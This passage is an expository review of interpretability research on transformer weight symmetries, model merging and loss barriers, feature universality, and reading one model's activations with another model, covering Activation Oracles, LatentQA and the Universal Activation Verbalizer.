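If the gains stay where they are, far fewer rotations and reflections preserve the model's behaviour. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves that when no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the model, the only ones that do are those that reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of some of them. For example, coordinate 17 of one model might be coordinate 203 of an equivalent model with its sign flipped. In a check of five public models, no two coordinates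 had matching gains in every layer, so this condition seems easy to meet.

Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing. This singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, and a general rotation moves that direction. For example, the vector (1, −1) has mean 0, but its rotated version (1.41, 0) has mean 0.71. Subtracting the mean is linear, however, so Ashkboos and colleagues fold it into the matrices that write to the stream. This leaves an RMSNorm with gains and offsets, and folding the gains into the next matrix makes rotation possible again. Without this rewriting, LayerNorm allows reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together, but not flipping only some of them.

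Sweeney tested these rules on real models. Random reorderings with sign flips changed the output scores of Llama-3.1-8B by less than 0.0001, which is within rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, where the rules forbid it, changed a score by as much as 105.8.

The averaging problem also appears at this scale. Sweeney relabelled the residual coordinates of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and mixed the relabelled weights with the originals in varying proportions. At the worst mixture, the prediction error was 6.36 nats higher than for either model alone. Undoing the relabelling before mixing removed the increase completely. In another test, the average of two models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-0.5B sorted news articles into topics with 91% accuracy. When Sweeney relabelled one of the models before averaging, accuracy fell to 27%. Matching the coordinates again restored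 it to 91%.

Some compression methods rotate real language models. Storing weights and activations with 4 bits per number saves memory, but a few unusually large values make the rounding worse. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models to remove these outliers. *SliceGPT* rotates the residual stream so that its least important directions line up with particular coordinates, then deletes those coordinates.

### Which activations stay the same

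The symmetries differ in which activations they alter. Yao and colleagues point out that a query-key change, for example, alters the queries and keys but not the residual stream.

| Change to the weights | Activations inside the layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder hidden units | Same values, new order | Unchanged |
| Rescale ReLU units or the linear branch of gated units | Rescaled | Unchanged |
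| Reorder attention heads | Same values, new order | Unchanged |
| Change the query-key coordinates | New queries and keys | Unchanged |
| Change the value-output coordinates | New values | Unchanged |
| Rotate the residual stream | Queries, keys, values and hidden units unchanged | Rotated |

An Activation Oracle reads the residual stream, so all but the last of these changes leave its input unchanged. Shuffling the 14,336 units within each layer of the target would not affect the oracle's answers, but it would give a reader of the weight file a completely different list. To this extent, activations are easier to read than weights, even across models, because the residual stream contains what each layer adds and not how the layer computed it.

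Multiplying everything written to the residual stream by the same positive number also leaves the model's output unchanged, because RMSNorm's output does not depend on the overall size of its input, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows. This rescaling changes the length of every residual vector, but an Activation Oracle discards that length, so its input would not change. A rotation would change the input, because the oracle keeps each vector's direction.

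### An oracle facing a rotated copy

The previous section used a residual stream of two numbers, (a, b). French text adds (3, 0) to it, the score of "le" is 2a + b, and the score of "the" is −a + b. Suppose someone rotates this model by a quarter-turn, so that every vector (a, b) becomes (−b, a).

| | Original | Rotated copy |
|---|---|---|
| French text adds | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Weights for "le" | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
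| Weights for "the" | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Effect on the score of "le" | +6 | +6 |
| Effect on the score of "the" | −3 | −3 |

Both models favour "le" after French text by the same amount. But a reader that has learned the original's directions would apply the original's weights to the copy's vector, (0, 3). It would find that the vector adds 3 to both "le" and "the", and so favours neither word.

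In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation sends any given direction to one almost perpendicular to it, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. An oracle trained on the original could still take the copy's activations as input, because they have the same number of dimensions, but it would probably produce its usual fluent answers about vectors it cannot interpret. Training it on more of the original's activations would not help. An oracle made from the copy and trained on the copy's activations could work as well as the first, because its own layers would be rotated too.

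Sweeney ran a related experiment with a LoRA adapter in place of an oracle. Like an oracle, an adapter learns to respond to particular directions in the residual stream. This adapter was trained to help Qwen2.5-1.5B judge whether film reviews were positive, and it raised accuracy from 52.5% to 94.5%. Sweeney then changed the order and signs of the base model's residual coordinates, which left its behaviour the same, and attached the adapter unchanged. Accuracy fell to 62.2%. Converting the adapter to the new coordinates restored accuracy to 94.4%, but converting only the order and not the signs gave 52.3%, no better than using no adapter. Reordering and sign flips are mild changes compared with a general rotation, which mixes all the coordinates.

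Activations therefore share a code only relative to one fixed set of weights. The oracle's success on fine-tuned variants fits this, since these variants mostly keep their base model's coordinates. Sweeney matched the coordinates of several base models to those of their descendants and found that 96.2% to 100% had kept their positions.

Yao and colleagues accept that a single model has only one set of weights, and that the directions in those weights are facts about that model. An oracle for one model loses nothing by using that model's own coordinates, even if others would have worked equally well. Problems arise when the oracle has to read another model, or when researchers report a direction or a numbered coordinate as a general finding. Yao and colleagues argue that researchers who report such a finding need to show that the direction or coordinate also appears in other training runs.

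If a model is an exact copy of another with its coordinates relabelled, the original coordinates are easy to recover by running the same text through both models and pairing the coordinates whose values rise and fall together, or exactly opposite to each other. This requires access to the activations or weights, because every relabelled copy gives the same outputs. On TinyLlama, Sweeney recovered a complete relabelling from as few as 22 tokens. An oracle could then read the copy after a simple translation of each vector, so this difference between models is only a matter of notation. Models trained separately also compute different functions, and may not match under any relabelling or rotation.

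## Differences that remain after matching coordinates

Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data with different random seeds, usually reach similar test scores, but their weights look unrelated. If only their arbitrary coordinates differ, a reader that had learned to interpret the first network's weights could interpret the second's after a single change of coordinates. But the networks may also have learned different features or solved the same problem by different methods, and changing coordinates cannot remove those differences.

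### The loss barrier

The usual test mixes the two sets of weights in varying proportions:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

The *loss barrier* is the highest loss at any λ between 0 and 1, minus the average loss of the two original networks. If it is close to zero, the networks are *linearly mode connected* (a "mode" here is a solution that training found). *BUMP* (2026) credits the definition to Frankle and colleagues (2020).

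The two-unit network from the previous section and its swapped copy compute the same function, but there is a barrier between them. On the input (1, 0), where both output 5, their mixture outputs 5 − 8λ + 8λ², which falls to 3 halfway. If 5 is the correct answer and the loss is the squared error, the loss rises from 0 to 4 and then falls back to 0 as λ goes from 0 to 1. Once the units are in the same order, every mixture is identical to the originals and the barrier disappears. Therefore, only the part of a barrier that remains after the best available relabelling of units could be evidence that two networks have learned different things.

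For language models, the barrier is measured in nats, and a barrier of b multiplies the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by e^b. A barrier of 0.18 raises perplexity by about 20%, and a barrier of 3.74 multiplies it by 42.

Independently trained networks usually have a large loss barrier between them before matching. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), however, reports that networks branched from the same early checkpoint can often be mixed without any relabelling. Even a short period of shared training seems to fix many of the arbitrary choices that matching would otherwise have to align.

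### Pairing up the units

One way to match two networks is to pair the units that respond alike to the same inputs, as Sweeney did with residual coordinates. Another, *weight matching*, pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights and needs no data. Either way the pairing has to be one-to-one, so two units may compete for the same partner. Take these similarity scores:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
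| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Pairing A1 with its best match, B1, leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.5. Standard algorithms can find the pairing with the best total even for thousands of units.

Weight matching is further complicated because a unit's incoming weights follow the order of the units in the previous layer, which also need matching. The usual algorithm fixes the unit order in every layer but one, finds the best order for that layer, and cycles through the layers until the match stops improving. It can get stuck on a pairing that is not the best overall.

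Transformers also need a rotation. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) solves exactly for the single rotation that brings the second model's residual-stream matrices as close as possible to the first's. It compares attention heads through two products, one of the query and key matrices and one of the value and output matrices, because each head's private coordinates cancel out of both. It then refines the result by *learned matching*, which mixes the two models, measures the mixture's error on training data, and adjusts the relabelling by gradient descent to reduce that error. These adjustments change how the mixtures behave but not how the original models behave.

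### From image classifiers to large language models

In 2021 Entezari, Sedghi, Saukh and Neyshabur conjectured that most barriers come from differences in the order of the hidden units, and that solutions found by ordinary training would be linearly connected once their units were matched. A year later Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa published practical matching algorithms in *Git Re-Basin* and used them to remove the barrier between independently trained image classifiers. They also gave a counterexample to the idea that all solutions lie in one connected region.

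Reordering alone did not work as well on transformers. Theus and colleagues trained two small six-layer GPT-2-style models and measured a barrier of 4.35 before matching. Learned matching reduced it to 1.58 when restricted to reorderings and to 0.41 when allowed to rotate the residual stream. For small image transformers, the barrier fell from 1.69 to 0.45 with reorderings and to 0.00 with rotation. Much of the apparent difference between these models was therefore due to their coordinates.

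Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the method to public models with up to about 7 billion parameters. They also adjusted the coordinates inside attention heads and transformed both models instead of fitting one to the other.

| Pair of models | Barrier before | Barrier after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformers, different seeds | 1.69 | 0.00 | Theus and colleagues |
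| Six-layer GPT-2-style models | 4.35 | 0.41 | Theus and colleagues |
| Pythia-160M, original and deduplicated data | 6.28 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia-6.9B, original and deduplicated data | 3.74 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| 1.8-billion-parameter models, different datasets | 7.50 | 0.55 | Li and Shen |
| OLMo-7B and its "twin" | 8.10 | 1.53 | Li and Shen |

Most of the barrier between the two 1.8-billion-parameter models disappeared, even though one was trained on educational web pages and the other on the Pile, a broad mixture of books, code, papers and web text. The models in each Pythia pair were trained on nearly the same text, and Li and Shen do not say whether they started from the same random weights.

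The low barriers overstate how well the models correspond, because the matching procedure learns from WikiText, the same collection of Wikipedia articles used for the test. For Pythia-6.9B, the procedure adjusts about 25 million numbers in the rotation and the value-output coordinates alone. After matching, a mixture with 10% of one model had a perplexity of 9.7, better than either original (13.2 and 13.0), so the procedure has probably tuned the mixtures to Wikipedia text as well as aligning the models. The halfway mixture (15.7) is 0.48 nats worse than this best mixture, well over twice the reported barrier.

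The loss is larger on other tasks. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B answered 83.9% correctly, compared with 64.4% for a matched mixture and 35.5% for an unmatched one. On PIQA, which asks for the more sensible of two ways to do something, the original scored 71.0% and the matched mixture scored 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Li and Shen acknowledge this limitation and suggest that more matching data might help.

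A barrier that remains after matching may only mean that the search missed a better transformation. Li and Shen prove that transforming both models gives no more freedom than transforming one, because a single transformation can always replace the two. Yet for Pythia-160M, the search that transformed both models reached a barrier of 0.18, while the search that transformed only one reached 0.27, missing a better solution that was available to it. OLMo's barrier of 1.53 could also come from either a real difference between the models or an incomplete search.

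The results of plain weight matching are more discouraging for anyone hoping to read weights directly. It cut the barrier between the small GPT-2-style models from 4.35 to 1.57, but for Pythia-1B it raised the barrier slightly, from 4.60 to 4.75. The correspondence between the larger models became useful for mixing only after the procedure had measured how mixtures performed on text. Theus and colleagues found that this later stage mostly corrected the rotation and left the pairing of units and heads essentially unchanged, so it seems easier to tell from the weights which units resemble each other than how the residual streams line up.

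### Neurons and features across random seeds

Mixing experiments test whole networks, but a more direct approach is to look for the same parts in each one. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared the neurons of five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds by recording their activations on 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs, and those neurons usually had a clear interpretation.

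If the GPT-2 models had been relabelled copies of each other, they would have shared almost all their neurons, in a different order. They clearly were not copies, but they could still have represented many of the same concepts, since one model might spread a concept over five neurons and another over eight. The result is also compatible with the low barriers, because matching can reduce a barrier even when the paired units are only roughly alike, whereas Gurnee and colleagues required a strong correlation.

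Researchers often deal with spread-out concepts by training a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns a long list of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is a candidate feature. One could train an autoencoder on each of two models and count the shared features, but the count would be hard to interpret because it would also depend on the autoencoders' random seeds.

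Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this effect in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They kept the model and the data the same and changed only the autoencoder's seed. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. Differences between models can't explain this, since there was only one model. Other autoencoder designs were more stable across seeds. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to break up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

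The figure also gives a baseline for comparing models. If two autoencoders for the same model share only 30% of their features, and autoencoders for two different models share 25% after translation, most of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders rather than from differences between the models. A comparison between models therefore needs to include the within-model figure, measured with autoencoders of the same size and design.

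### Two ways to add on a clock

In tiny networks, researchers can sometimes work out the whole learned method and check whether it recurs. The best-studied task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face: with a modulus of 12, 8 + 7 gives 3. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues examined a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. It placed each number a on a circle:

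a → (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113

The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far around the circle each step goes. The network then multiplied coordinates together and used the identity

cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb = cos w(a + b)

to find the angle of the sum. A candidate answer c gets the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. The network added up such scores at several frequencies.

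Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas (2023) described a second method in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They named the method above the Clock. The Pizza instead takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint's direction depends on the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on a − b. The score for c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

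On a 12-hour clock face, 2 and 8 are opposite each other, and so are 3 and 9. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza method cannot distinguish a sum of 10 from a sum of 0 at this frequency, although the Clock method can. Other frequencies can supply the missing information, and with a prime modulus like 113 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the Pizza method's scores are still weaker for some pairs than for others. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in the training settings or the initial weights could change which method a network learned, and that some networks used both at once.

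For a while this was a standard example of networks learning different algorithms for the same task. McCracken and colleagues reject that interpretation in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), arguing that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. On a clock face, for example, knowing that an hour leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4 identifies it as 11. Each frequency in the networks similarly narrows down the likely answers, and together the frequencies single out one. A follow-up by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), directly compares the designs associated with the Clock and the Pizza and concludes that their representations are equivalent.

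So whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. Even if all networks learn the same general method, the frequencies they use vary from run to run. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda reached a similar conclusion for a wider class of arithmetic tasks. They could describe the whole family of possible solutions, but which ones a given network learned was arbitrary.

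Networks that use different frequencies differ by more than a choice of coordinates. With k = 1, the numbers 0 and 8 are about 25 degrees apart on the circle. With k = 14, they are only about 3 degrees apart, because 8 × 14 is 112, one step short of a full turn. A rotation preserves the angles between vectors, so it cannot turn one arrangement into the other. A reader that had memorised the directions in the first network would therefore fail on the second even after the best possible rotation, though one that had learned the general scheme could still succeed if it first worked out which frequencies the network uses. Nobody knows how far language models resemble these toy networks, where a few frequencies out of 56 are enough and training does little to favour any of them. Natural language may constrain what a model learns much more tightly.

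### The universal weight subspace hypothesis

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that separate models share weight structure. They analysed more than 1,200 models and concluded that networks with the same architecture converge on a shared low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their initial weights or training data.

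Kaushik and colleagues stack the weights of the same layer from many models, subtract an average, and find the directions along which the weights vary most. If a few directions cover most of the variation, one can store those directions once and describe each model by its coefficients along them. To test the directions, they rebuild a model from its coefficients and measure how well it still works, often after leaving that model out of the stack.

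The method compresses weights well. For 500 LoRA adapters trained on different language tasks, 16 or fewer directions per layer held most of the information. On nine tasks left out of the stack, the rebuilt adapters had an average text-overlap score of 72.3, compared with 73.7 for the originals. With only 50 adapters in the stack, the score was 55.8, so estimating the subspace takes many adapters. Directions from outside the subspace worked much worse. In another test, an image model learning to sort pictures into 100 categories reached 90.1% accuracy by adjusting about 10,000 coefficients, compared with 92.8% when all 86 million weights could change.

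But these models mostly share a starting point. All 500 adapters modify the same version of Mistral-7B, and the 50 Llama models are fine-tuned too. Kaushik and colleagues write that the roughly 500 image transformers vary in initialization, but list them as fine-tuned models of one standard type, and many of the models' names contain "finetuned". Models derived from one base will resemble each other because they inherit its weights. The averaging step does not remove these shared weights, because it subtracts one average per feature, not the base model's full matrix. The adapters are better evidence in this respect because they contain only the changes to the base model's weights.

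Nine image classifiers started from separate random weights, which makes them the most relevant case. Left-out models rebuilt from directions that covered 80% of the variation averaged 77.9% accuracy, against 81.0% for the originals. However, these directions describe the shapes of individual filters, which are much smaller than a layer. Each filter covers a tiny patch of an image, often 3 by 3 positions, and the analysis pools all the filters in a layer to find common shapes. A 3-by-3 filter is a list of nine numbers, so there can be at most nine independent shapes. Many of the layers have 1-by-1 filters, which are single numbers and can always be rebuilt exactly. The test shows that separately trained classifiers use similar filter shapes, perhaps edges and smooth patches, but it doesn't take into account which channels each filter connects, so relabelling the channels would not change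 the result.

Without matching, models probably can't share much more than this, because random initialization and ordinary training treat all hidden units alike. If a run can end with a certain set of weights, it is equally likely to end with the same weights with the hidden units in any other order. Over many runs, the variation along the hidden-unit axis must then be spread evenly over all directions, except possibly the one in which every unit has the same value, so no small set of preferred directions can arise there. Such a set can arise along axes whose order means the same thing in every model, such as the positions within an image filter, or among models that inherited their order from a common base.

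Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They present their theory as motivation, not proof, and it applies most closely to the weights of actual networks when the models were fine-tuned from shared weights. The two factors of a LoRA adapter are not unique, so their analysis describes the particular factors that training produced. They also cannot yet say much about what individual directions mean.

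Even if two models' weights lie in the same subspace, the same coordinates can have different effects in each model. Suppose both sets of weights lie in a plane with coordinates (a, b). Increasing a might strengthen French vocabulary in one model and make answers more polite in the other, even though the coordinates compress both sets of weights equally well. If the models come from the same base model, the surrounding matrices are nearly the same, so a given change to the weights should have a similar effect in each. For unrelated models, the coordinates would shorten the reader's input, but it would still have to find out what each coordinate does in each model.

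## Reading activations across different models

An Activation Oracle can rely on one model's fixed weights to give each direction a consistent meaning. A reader of activations from several separately trained models can't rely on that. If such a reader fails, having many models is enough to make interpretation difficult, even when the weights aren't part of the input.

### A reader from another family

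Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) believe their paper, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, includes the first test of such readers across model families. They trained two models to read activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the *LatentQA* questions. One reader was Llama itself, and the other was Ministral-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size from another developer. They then asked both readers for simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

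| Question | Llama reads Llama's layer 15 | Ministral reads Llama's layer 15 | Ministral reads the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Food's country | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Product's maker | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

The last column shows that Ministral could name most of the currencies when given the text, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it named none when given Llama's vectors instead. It apparently could not identify which country the vectors represented.

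The researchers also tried Patchscopes, a method that inserts a single activation into the prompt of an untrained model. To use it across model families, they fitted a matrix and an offset that converted Llama's activations for Ministral. Ministral scored between 0.00 and 0.14, but Llama scored only 0.04 to 0.22 on its own activations, so this result is weak evidence about how well the conversion worked.

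A reader model can also report facts from its own training as if they came from the target model. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama on biographies of invented people, then had it read the activations of an ordinary Llama that had never seen them. The *LatentQA* reader still gave the invented attributes 12% to 45% of the time, though lucky guesses could account for some of this because each attribute had at most ten possible values. The error is harder to detect when the two models come from different developers, because their knowledge will differ on many subjects.

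### Do models explain themselves better?

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) compared several explainers on one target, Llama-3.1-8B. Each explainer received a direction from the target's residual stream and described the kind of text that activates it. The training directions were sparse autoencoder features that already had descriptions. The tests used held-out features and whole activations, which were absent from the training set.

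For held-out features, a language model rated how well the new description matched the existing one. For whole activations, another model used the description to predict how strongly each token would activate the direction, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | Held-out features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
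| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection fitted in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Lookup of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Qwen did almost as well as the target on features like those it had trained on, but worse than a simple lookup on whole activations. The target also needed far less data. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 89% of its final score on whole activations, while Qwen reached 46% of its own final score, which was lower than the target's.

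The two rows for the 70-billion-parameter Llama are the most informative. Its vectors are twice as wide as the target's, so a matrix called the projection has to convert between them. In one run, the projection started with random values. In the other, the researchers first ran the same web text through both models and fitted the projection to bring the converted activations close to the larger model's own. Fitting the projection first raised the score from 12.6 to 33.8, closing more than half of the gap to the target.

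An explainer doesn't need to be the target model, since Llama-3-8B did equally well. Explainers did better the more similar their activations were to the target's. General ability also matters. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 at describing the features, compared with 43.5 for Gemma-2-9B itself and 34.5 for Llama.

Li, Guo and colleagues call the own-model advantage "privileged access". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reply that it "follows from the architecture". A model necessarily works in its own representational space, whereas another model needs extra training to align the two spaces. In their view, introspection would require the model to represent facts about its own internal states, not merely use them. The fitted-projection result supports this reply, because aligning the spaces better removed much of the other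 model's disadvantage.

However, the advantage also appears when the explainer receives only text. In another test by Li, Guo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as "Hint: B", and the explainers predicted how its answer would change without the hint. Qwen's predictions about itself were exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama's predictions about Qwen. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) similarly found that a model's written explanations helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer.

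Mismatched coordinates can't explain these results. Introspection could, but Singh and colleagues describe a simpler explanation, self-simulation, in which a model works out what it would answer and uses the result. Another model trying to predict that answer in the same way would simulate the wrong system. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour, and concluded from transfer tests between models that the improvement need not come from privileged access.

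### What a rotation leaves unchanged

Translation between models can work only if their activations have something in common. One candidate is the set of angles between them. Take two vectors of length 1:

u = (1, 0) and v = (0.5, 0.87)

Their cosine is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.5. A quarter-turn, which takes (a, b) to (−b, a), gives

u′ = (0, 1) and v′ = (−0.87, 0.5)

Every coordinate is different, but the cosine is 0 × (−0.87) + 1 × 0.5, which is still 0.5. If u and v represent "cat" and "dog", both words have different coordinates in the two models, but the similarity between them is the same.

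Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, turned this into a common code. They choose a list of inputs, called anchors, and replace each vector x with its cosines to the anchors' vectors:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ))

The 17th number now means "similarity to anchor 17" in every model. Rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale do not affect it.

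They tested the method on Word2Vec and FastText, two older systems that assign a vector to each word. For about 20,000 English words, the average cosine between a word's vectors in the two systems was 0.01, which means the vectors were practically unrelated. After conversion with 300 randomly chosen anchor words, the average was 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other system was usually the same word.

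The method assumes that both models have nearly the same angles, which isn't always true. For example, the modular-addition networks in the previous section had different angles when they used different frequencies. Stretching some axes more than others also changes angles. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) replaces the cosine with an inner product that first equalizes the spread of the data in every direction. In principle, this makes the result stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates.

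Both versions also require a known correspondence between the anchors in one model and those in the other. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) states this requirement explicitly, describing the method as a transformation based on "a data correspondence across latent spaces".

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis: as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the models are trained on different data or when one processes images and another text. If the hypothesis is right, cross-model readers should become easier to build as models improve.

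The main evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours in vision and language models. For each photograph in a captioned set, researchers list the ten others that a vision model places closest to it and the ten captions that a language model places closest to its caption. They then count how many photographs on the first list have their captions on the second. With 1,001 photographs, unrelated models would share 1% of their neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grew with the capability of the models.

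*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size can inflate scores for how similar two models' representations are. Global measures compare all the pairwise similarities in two models at once, and some of them give even unrelated representations higher scores as the vectors get wider. Many studies also report only the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 80-layer models have 6,400, so larger models have more chances of a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which caption went with which photograph and counting only similarity above the shuffled level. The convergence in global measures then largely disappeared. The representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call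 this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the neighbour test on much larger collections, one with 15 million items. In many of its examples, the vision model and the language model each found a better match in the larger collection, but no longer the same one. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) defended a broader kind of agreement, using the shortest network of links that connects all the items.

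Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict partly because some of their tests are stricter than others. The ten nearest items are the closest 1% of a collection of 1,000 but only the closest 0.001% of a collection of a million, so a ten-neighbour test is much stricter in the larger collection. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable. They also found that about 88% of the links shared by the networks joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test of shared links mostly repeats the neighbour test. For the global measures, the correction for choosing the best layers can remove a real trend. The trend kept its direction when the layers were fixed, so they consider global convergence an open question.

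Most of this work compares vision models with language models, which is probably harder than comparing two language models. Still, agreement between two models about which inputs are similar is a weak basis for using a reader built for one on the other. Both models could group the same astronomy texts together but encode "moon" so differently that the reader could not identify the word in the second model.

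### Translation without paired texts

Every method so far requires inputs that both models have processed. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed this requirement with vec2vec, which translates between embedding models. These models turn a whole text into a single vector for purposes such as search. They proposed a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models with the same objective and type of data share enough structure that one can learn to translate between them without matched examples.

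For each pair of models they took a million short texts per side, with no text on both sides. An input adapter A₁ carries the first model's vectors into a common space, a shared network T processes them, and an output adapter B₂ produces vectors for the second model:

F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁

A second route, F₂, goes the other way. Four training objectives take the place of matched examples:

- A competing network tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, which pushes the translations towards the right overall distribution.
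- A vector that goes into the common space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- So should a vector translated to the other model and back.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between vectors.

On new texts from the same source, the translated vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.92 with the true vectors. In batches of 8,192 candidates, the correct vector was the closest to the translation for 82% to 100% of texts, depending on the models. Three of the models were built on BERT, an older language model, and between these three, matching untranslated vectors found the right text at least 99% of the time. These models may have kept coordinates from BERT, much as fine-tuned language models keep those of their base model.

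Results were much worse on unfamiliar material. In translation from a model called Granite to one called GTE, the share of correct matches fell from 95% on the original kind of text to 8% on medical records, while the average cosine barely changed (0.87 and 0.85). Medical records may resemble one another, which would make the right one harder to pick out, but the result shows that a translation can have a high cosine and still lose the details that distinguish texts. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) later replaced the networks with linear transformations.

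Embedding models are a favourable case for unpaired translation because their training explicitly places similar texts close together. A language model's residual stream also carries information for predicting the next token, and its contents change from layer to layer. Success with embeddings makes unpaired translation plausible for residual streams but does not show that it works.

### One reader with many adapters

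The *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reads the internal activations of language models with the help of known texts. It combines one reader, usually Qwen3-4B, with a separate adapter for each target model and layer. The adapter turns a single activation into a sequence of vectors that the reader processes as if they were word embeddings.

Training has two stages. The first uses about 469,000 texts of at most 64 tokens and trains only the adapter, keeping the reader frozen. The adapter learns to turn the target's activation at some position in a text into vectors from which the reader can reconstruct the text up to that point. The second stage trains the adapter together with a LoRA adapter on the reader, using about 951,000 questions and answers about such texts.

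For a new target, the researchers can freeze the whole reader, including its LoRA adapter, and train only a new activation adapter. The table gives average BERTScores, which measure how close an answer's meaning is to that of the reference answer (higher is better).

| Method | Qwen3-4B's activations | Llama-3.1-8B's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Activation Verbalizer, target reads itself | 0.344 | 0.379 |
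| Universal Activation Verbalizer, Qwen3-4B trained to read Llama | – | 0.369 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer, frozen reader with a new adapter | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Activation Oracle, target reads itself | 0.234 | 0.362 |
| *LatentQA*, target reads itself | 0.327 | 0.370 |

In these tests, a reader from a different model family did almost as well as one from the same family. Qwen scored only 0.010 lower on Llama's activations than Llama did, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and for Gemma-3-4B there was no clear difference. The 4-billion-parameter reader also worked on Yi-1.5-34B, a much larger model. The test questions came from the same 15 sources as the training questions, which may have favoured the new method over the older ones.

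This result differs from Ministral's failure to read Llama, possibly because the training was different. Ministral learned from the *LatentQA* questions directly, with no earlier stage for matching the two models. The Universal Activation Verbalizer also scored lower without its first training stage. The two tests use different questions, so they can't establish the cause, but together they suggest that a reader can interpret another model's activations if it gets enough training on translating between the two models.

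The gap is also small because all the readers were only modestly accurate. Two language models judged samples of 50 answers per task. On factual questions, they rated the topic at least partly right in 64% to 70% of answers and the details in only 24% to 30%. For one-sentence summaries, the figures were 8% to 16% for topic and 4% to 6% for details. Own-model readers had their most consistent lead on factual questions, which depend most on detail.

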